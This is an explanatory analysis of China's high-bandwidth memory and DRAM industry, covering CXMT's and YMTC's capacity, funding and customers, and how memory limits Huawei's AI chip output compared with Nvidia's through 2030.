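Grunewald and Akula's estimate of chips with Chinese HBM is 2.5 times Epoch AI's, but the two sources differ even more on the amount of memory. Grunewald and Akula assumed 7 million Chinese stacks, while Epoch AI's figures imply only about 1.5 million, including those that go to other designers. Grunewald and Akula also assumed that each chip uses eight stacks. The 950DT uses four, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 1.2 million 950DTs, with 30% lost in packaging.

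If Chinese producers made 1.5 million stacks of 24 GB each, HBM output outside China would be about 100 times Chinese output, calculated by the same method as the "70 times" figure. Even that ratio looks low, given the late start of HBM3E production in China.

CFR did not model memory. Its middle case uses the high end of public estimates of Huawei's production, and its aggressive case doubles that. CFR also assumed that half of Huawei's 2026 chips would be 910Cs, a larger share than in Epoch AI's model, and that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips. The two groups still get similar percentages because Huawei stays far behind Nvidia under any of these assumptions. Their agreement is weaker evidence about memory, because CFR's figures would be the same if logic were the bottleneck.

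### Can larger systems make up for it?

Huawei connects more chips in one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips with fast links, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD can join 8,192. Such systems suit mixture-of-experts models because an operator can spread the experts over many chips and combine the chips' memory and bandwidth.

With 910Cs, the CloudMatrix has a combined memory bandwidth of about 1,230 TB/s, about twice the 576 TB/s of a rack of B300s, but it uses 3,072 HBM stacks where Nvidia's rack uses 576. Larger systems make up for weak chips by using more of them, which doesn't help when memory limits the number of chips. All 240,000 of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would fill only 29 SuperPoDs.

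The size of a SuperPoD also makes it harder to connect its chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Messages between distant chips have to share links with other traffic, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

### What software can do

Better software can get more out of the same memory. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The company compares this with rival models running on Nvidia's GB300, which has at least twice the bandwidth. MiniMax's method includes moving the key-value cache from HBM to solid-state drives.

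Flash is far too slow to replace HBM for data that the chip reads at every step, but it can hold parts of the cache that the chip needs less often, which leaves room in HBM for more users at once. This suits China's memory industry because YMTC is much closer to the world leaders in flash than CXMT is in HBM.

MiniMax's result doesn't show that the two chips are equally good, because the models are different. A model that reads fewer weights per token will generate text faster on any chip. The Nvidia figure also depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites tests in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. Techniques that save memory on an Ascend chip can usually save it on an Nvidia chip too.

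In other cases, software has made Huawei's chips less competitive than their specifications suggest. CFR reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although on paper it has about 80% of the computing power. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

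Epoch AI thinks Huawei could improve its software faster as more Chinese companies use its chips and report problems. Chinese developers have a strong reason to help because they can't get all the Nvidia chips they want.

### Imported chips

Buying finished chips from Nvidia avoids the memory shortage because they come with HBM. This doesn't raise China's output but can give Chinese AI companies much more computing power. IFP estimated in March 2026 that American rules could allow exports of up to about one million H200s. These would contain 141 million GB of HBM, six times as much as the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory.

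IFP calculated that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power that China could produce itself in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply a smaller effect. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, so a million of them would add 1 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000. The two groups disagree mainly about China's domestic output, which IFP's ratio implies is about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

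Permission to export H200s to China hasn't guaranteed their delivery. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by January, according to IFP. Nvidia made about 250,000 new ones, then reportedly stopped in early March while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and used the production capacity for its newer Rubin chips. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Beijing had given its approval and production for China would restart.

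## How fast could Chinese producers catch up?

If CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis forecasts, the gap in HBM output could shrink from more than 100 to 1 in 2026 to about 16 to 1 in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia in computing power, because Nvidia's newer chips do much more computation per gigabyte of memory. The gap in ordinary memory is already much smaller. How fast it closes depends on money, customers and how many factories the Korean firms build.

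### Money from the stock market

CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in Shanghai on July 27, 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT becomes China’s most valuable A-share company after $8.6 billion IPO*). Two weeks earlier, *IPO to ignite domestic memory sector* (China Daily, 2026) had reported a planned sale of 29.5 billion yuan. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) gives a maximum of 66.6 billion yuan. This maximum probably includes an option to sell extra shares, since it is 15% higher than Li's figure.

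CXMT's share price rose 466% on the first day of trading, according to *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO, boosting confidence in China’s semiconductor capabilities* (Ma and Tao, 2026). Ang reports that within a week CXMT was worth $523 billion, more than any other company listed in mainland China. That figure seems to exclude a 9% rise on the Friday, which would bring the value to about $570 billion.

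CXMT got none of this increase, because it had already sold its new shares at the issue price. China Money Network's *CXMT Shares Debut in Shanghai Following Asia's Largest IPO of 2026* (2026) also reports that only 6.73% of the shares trade freely, so a few buyers can move the price a lot. A high price would still help CXMT if it sold more shares. At the price a week after the listing, the shares it sold in July would have raised about 385 billion yuan.

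For now, CXMT is getting more money from its profits than from its listing. Net profit attributable to shareholders was 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter alone, almost as much as the listing raised.

YMTC's parent company, which wholly owns it, has applied to raise 33 billion yuan in a Shanghai IPO. The exchange accepted the application on August 21, which only starts the review (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*). The parent would sell a 10–12% stake in itself, which implies a total value of 275 to 330 billion yuan, less than a tenth of CXMT's. It plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan on upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion on research into new flash and faster storage products.

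YMTC needs new production lines if it wants to grow. Its parent's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 47.0 billion yuan, about three times the quarterly average for 2025, but the average price of its flash rose by 173%. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in volume:

(47.0 ÷ 15.8) ÷ 2.73 = 1.09

YMTC therefore sold only about 9% more flash than in an average quarter of 2025, and 황 reports that its factories were running near full capacity.

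### State support

The Chinese government invests in both companies and helps bring them customers. Its main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about $95 billion, according to Jo. The fund's third phase, launched in 2024, covers the whole supply chain and lists HBM among its priorities. State-owned shareholders held more than 35% of CXMT before the listing, and state money kept the company operating through its years of losses. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore (NUS), told Ang that the government requires local technology companies to use domestic memory suppliers.

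CXMT's rivals have more money, though. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, including about $300 billion in 2026. This is the money left after paying for investments such as factories. The $8.6 billion that CXMT raised is less than 3% of the 2026 figure, and the whole Big Fund is less than a third of it.

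State funding gives Chinese producers an advantage because the government can wait longer for a return. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor at Sangmyung University in South Korea, told Jo that China is not seeking short-term profit, because its chip program is part of its competition with the United States in AI and military technology.

### Apple and other customers

The shortage also gave CXMT a chance to win Apple as a customer. In July, the Financial Times reported that Apple was testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China. In August, Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the tests included iPhones and MacBooks and that Apple was asking the White House to approve the chips for products sold in China. Apple had also been negotiating with YMTC.

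Seven senators from both parties, led by Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer, tried to stop the purchases. In a letter released on July 30 (US Senate, 2026), they asked Apple to promise not to use memory from CXMT or YMTC in any product sold anywhere. They argued that Apple's approval would encourage other buyers, and that once Apple had qualified the chips for devices sold in China, it could easily use them in devices sold elsewhere. They also noted that from December 2027 federal agencies may not buy products that contain either company's chips.

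Apple had been in this position before. In 2022 it considered YMTC's flash for the iPhone and dropped the idea after pressure from Congress.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also opposed the new plan. But *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that no rule prevents Apple from buying Chinese memory chips off the shelf. Micron's executives had told officials about their own concerns, according to *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (박, 2026).

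The senators wanted an answer by August 21. Five days later, Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, described Apple's request to buy Chinese RAM as still entangled in relations between Washington and Beijing. According to one rumor, Donald Trump would use the request as a bargaining chip with Xi Jinping in September, but AppleInsider, in *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026), doubted that the rumor had any basis.

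An approval would have done little to raise CXMT's output in 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reports that CXMT had no spare production that year and gave priority to Chinese buyers such as ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi. Any chips for Apple would therefore have come out of another customer's share. CXMT's prices were reportedly as high as those of its rivals, and sometimes higher.

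Apple's approval would help CXMT more once memory is plentiful again and suppliers have to compete for orders, because buyers would find it harder to drop a supplier that has passed Apple's tests. Kong expects most global firms to use CXMT only as a second source, so its sales abroad would be the first to fall when demand weakens.

### New factories on both sides

China's largest memory makers plan to have new facilities running in 2027, according to a Nikkei report cited by Semafor. YMTC's third factory in Wuhan was due to start around the end of 2026.

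Epoch AI reproduces SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM each month and what share of its DRAM capacity this represents. Dividing the number of wafers by that share gives CXMT's total DRAM capacity. The 2030 row combines an analysts' forecast that CXMT will triple its capacity with Epoch AI's extrapolation of the HBM share.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity | Total DRAM wafers per month |
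|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 265,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |
| 2030 | About 300,000 | About 30% | About 1,050,000 |

CXMT would add capacity for 150,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 2028, and almost half of it would go to HBM. Its capacity for ordinary DRAM would grow by only 25% in those two years.

To meet the forecast for 2030, CXMT would have to add about 275,000 wafers a month of capacity in each of 2029 and 2030, compared with 75,000 per year until then. It would then have almost 50% more capacity than Samsung, the largest producer, has now.

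Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are expanding too. Epoch AI expects them to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package AI memory. Counterpoint, cited by 凤凰网, expects most of the industry's major new factories to start only in 2028.

That makes 2027 the best year for CXMT to increase its share of wafer capacity. If the three leaders' combined capacity stayed at 1.7 million wafers a month, CXMT's share of the four companies' capacity would rise from 17% at the end of 2026 to 20% a year later. The actual gain will probably be smaller, because the leaders will add some capacity in 2027.

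All four companies can also get more memory from their existing factories by moving to denser processes. CXMT may gain more from this at first because it has just begun moving to its latest process, but its later moves will be more expensive without EUV lithography.

### HBM production in 2028

Epoch AI uses the same model it used for 2026 to convert the wafer forecast into finished chips. It projects that Chinese memory makers will start more HBM wafers and lose less memory to defects, shrinking Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's figures include only Chinese-made memory, not smuggled or stockpiled stacks.

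The 11-fold gap is between two chip designers, but it also gives a rough answer for the memory makers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 44% of the world's HBM in 2028. It gives Huawei 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which comes to about 68% of Chinese output:

world output ÷ Chinese output = 11 × 0.68 ÷ 0.44 = 17

Production outside China works out to about 107 times production in China in 2026 and about 16 times in 2028. These estimates are the closest equivalents to the New York Times's "70 times", and they imply that the gap could narrow almost sevenfold in two years.

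The schedule is one of the two assumptions that matter most here, and it already looks too early because CXMT only began limited production of HBM3E around November 2026. Finishing a chip takes five months from the start of its wafer, so chips finished in 2028 come from wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028. If capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures, CXMT will start about 725,000 HBM wafers in that period. If everything happens a year later than forecast, it will start only about 385,000, and Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will be about 21-fold.

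Epoch AI's other assumption, about yield, is fairly cautious. Its figures imply that Huawei will get about 270 million GB of Chinese HBM in 2028, nearly 12 times as much as in 2026. CXMT's wafers increase only eightfold and Huawei's share of them falls slightly, so each wafer has to provide about two-thirds more usable memory. A rise in yield from 25% to a little over 40%, close to Morgan Stanley's estimate in December, would achieve this. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, the gap would shrink to about sevenfold.

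Better yields could make up for a late start, but CXMT improves its yield by making HBM, so a company that starts a year late will probably also be a year behind in yield.

Huawei plans to raise the memory bandwidth of its AI chips from 4 TB/s in the Ascend 950DT to 14.4 TB/s in the Ascend 970, due in the last quarter of 2028. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to have memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by then, which would still be less advanced than the HBM4 that Korean firms sell today.

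### Why computing power would still differ 100-fold

A smaller gap in memory does not narrow the gap in computing power by the same amount, because the amount of arithmetic that each company pairs with a gigabyte also changes. Epoch AI multiplies the two:

| Nvidia ÷ Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | About 200 | About 100 |
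| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM grows about eightfold, from 120,000 H100-equivalents to just under a million, while Nvidia's output grows about fourfold, from 23 million to nearly 100 million. The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's therefore falls by about half, from roughly 190 to roughly 100.

Nvidia's chips will improve faster than Huawei's, partly because TSMC can print about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC, a ratio Epoch AI expects to last until 2030. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, mostly by using more or larger dies, since SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser. Most of Nvidia's chips in 2028 will be Rubin Ultras, which Epoch AI expects to have at least nine times the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 960, Huawei's main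 chip that year.

However, Nvidia is also short of memory and may put less of it on each chip, so part of the increase from 2.7 to 9 has little to do with better technology. According to early reports, the Rubin Ultra would have 1 TB of HBM, but Nvidia has since considered versions with as little as 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB.

This choice has a large effect on the result. If all of Nvidia's chips in 2028 were Rubin Ultras with 1 TB, Nvidia would get only a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte as Epoch AI assumes. The factor of 9 would drop to about 2.3, and Nvidia's total advantage would be about 25 times. With 192 GB per chip, the total advantage would be over 130 times. Nvidia can widen its lead in computing power by putting less memory on each chip, as long as TSMC can supply the extra logic dies.

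Huawei could do the same, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC for every gigabyte of memory, so easing the memory shortage would create a shortage of logic dies. A chip with less memory per unit of arithmetic is also less suitable for decode. Measured by total bandwidth, Huawei's output rises more relative to Nvidia's, from 1.4% to 3.2%.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2028 have wide margins of error, but even at the end of the range most favorable to Huawei, the gap in computing power is more than 20-fold.

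### Smuggling and the outlook for 2030

Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's AI chip output, but not close to Nvidia's. In a hypothetical Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI calls it implausible that smugglers could bring in ten times Huawei's domestic supply of HBM. That would be about 2.7 billion GB, or more than 70% of all the HBM that TrendForce expected the world to make in 2026. It would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or hundreds of billions at the $4,000 per unit that a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026.

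In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China in 2030, other Chinese companies, including XMC, JHICC and Swaysure, join CXMT in making HBM, and the country's DRAM capacity reaches 2 million wafers a month. If 30% of those wafers went to HBM, China would start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030.

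Two million wafers a month is more than the combined capacity of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron today. Chinese producers would have to build that capacity in four years, with chipmaking tools they still mostly import. Some published estimates put China's capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. At that level, all else equal, Huawei's output would be about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

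These calculations are much rougher than the ones for 2028. Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it will sell in 2030, so Epoch AI assumed that performance keeps doubling with each generation. It also assumed 384 GB of HBM per chip, a figure it considers highly uncertain.

Huawei could also make more chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM, though nothing in its published plans through 2029 suggests it will. Later, it hopes to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and possibly to put memory directly above the logic. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips made on a much finer process.

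### Rapid catch-up or a lasting lead?

Chen Gang, deputy director of the East Asian Institute at NUS, expects rapid progress. He told Ang that CXMT and YMTC can use China's huge capital market and government support to expand production and research much faster than their foreign competitors. Kong, from the same institute, expects state investment, guaranteed domestic demand and interest from companies like Apple to reinforce each other, but thinks relations with the United States will always slow progress.

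The wafer capacity figures support Chen Gang. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's capacity grew by about a third in 2026, while Samsung's hardly changed. But his argument depends mainly on money, and the foreign producers have far more of it. Their capacity should grow faster once their new factories open.

Barbora Valockova of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore doubts that the boom is strong evidence that Chinese producers are catching up. She argues that AI demand, shortages and state support have distorted the market, and that foreign companies will adopt Chinese memory selectively. Most of CXMT's revenue growth in 2026 came from higher prices, which is consistent with her view.

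Valockova and Chen Gang are partly addressing different questions. Chen predicts how fast two memory companies will grow, while Valockova judges whether China is catching up across the whole chip industry, including logic and chipmaking tools. CXMT could become one of the three largest DRAM makers even if China still depends on ASML.

Korean experts base their confidence in Korea's lead on manufacturing skill. In February 2026 they thought the gap in DRAM had narrowed sharply over a decade but considered the gap in HBM the widest of all. CXMT's low HBM3E yield later that year supported their view of HBM.

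Shim Dae-yong, the former SK Hynix executive, adds that older kinds of memory lose value quickly after their peak, so a company that dominates them gains little in the long run. This did not hold in 2026, when makers of DDR3 and DDR4 increased their revenue faster than the leaders did, but it could hold again once the shortage ends.

Chinese-made lithography machines could change these forecasts more than another share sale would. According to Ang, The Information reported in July 2026 that an unnamed Chinese company had started making immersion DUV machines. If these machines work well enough for DRAM, CXMT could keep expanding with multiple patterning even if the United States persuaded or forced ASML to stop selling its own immersion DUV machines to China.

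For HBM4E and later generations, CXMT would probably need EUV. Jo cites a Reuters report that China has completed a prototype EUV machine and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028. Analysts expect commercial production closer to 2030, and Epoch AI expects it later. By then, Samsung and SK Hynix will have used EUV for DRAM for years.

### If memory prices fall

Counterpoint expects memory prices to stay high in 2027. TechInsights thinks long-term contracts could make later price swings milder than in the past and keep profits above their old average. But contracts cover only part of the market, and new factories from both sides will add a lot of supply from 2028. If CXMT triples its capacity by 2030, its own added output will help push prices down.

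A return to the prices of late 2025 would cut CXMT's profits enormously without making its chips unprofitable to produce. The average DRAM price rose about 4.5 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan and production costs of about 12.4 billion. At the old prices, its gross profit in billions of yuan would have been:

118.7 ÷ 4.5 − 12.4 = 14.0

That is still a healthy gross margin of 53%, but the profit is 87% less than the 106 billion yuan CXMT actually made. The real drop would probably be larger, because the ordinary DRAM that CXMT sells rose in price more than average. CXMT would have far less of its own money for new factories, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise more from investors. YMTC should cope with a similar fall in prices, since it had a gross margin of 35% in 2025, before most of the price increase.

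In a deeper slump, like the one in 2023, the state would have to decide how much to pay for growth. If it covered CXMT's losses again while Samsung and SK Hynix postponed factories to protect their profits, CXMT could gain market share. The senators who wrote to Apple fear this outcome and compare memory to steel, batteries and shipbuilding, where they say subsidized Chinese capacity drove Western producers out of business. But the Korean firms are well placed to resist because they have lower costs and will enter the next slump with profits from the current boom.

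Lower prices for ordinary DRAM could also speed up China's move into HBM. TechInsights estimates that HBM costs about three times as much to make as ordinary DRAM but currently sells for about the same price per gigabyte. At those prices, memory makers have little commercial reason to convert their lines to HBM, and CXMT has even less because of its poor yield. At a 25% yield, one of its HBM wafers provides roughly 375 GB of working memory. If the same wafer could provide 1,200 GB of ordinary DRAM, HBM would have to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue.

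Chinese chip designers may be willing to pay that much, since smuggled HBM already costs them several times the normal price. As ordinary DRAM gets cheaper, CXMT gives up less revenue for each wafer it moves to HBM. A slump could therefore slow CXMT's overall growth but raise the share of its wafers that go to HBM.
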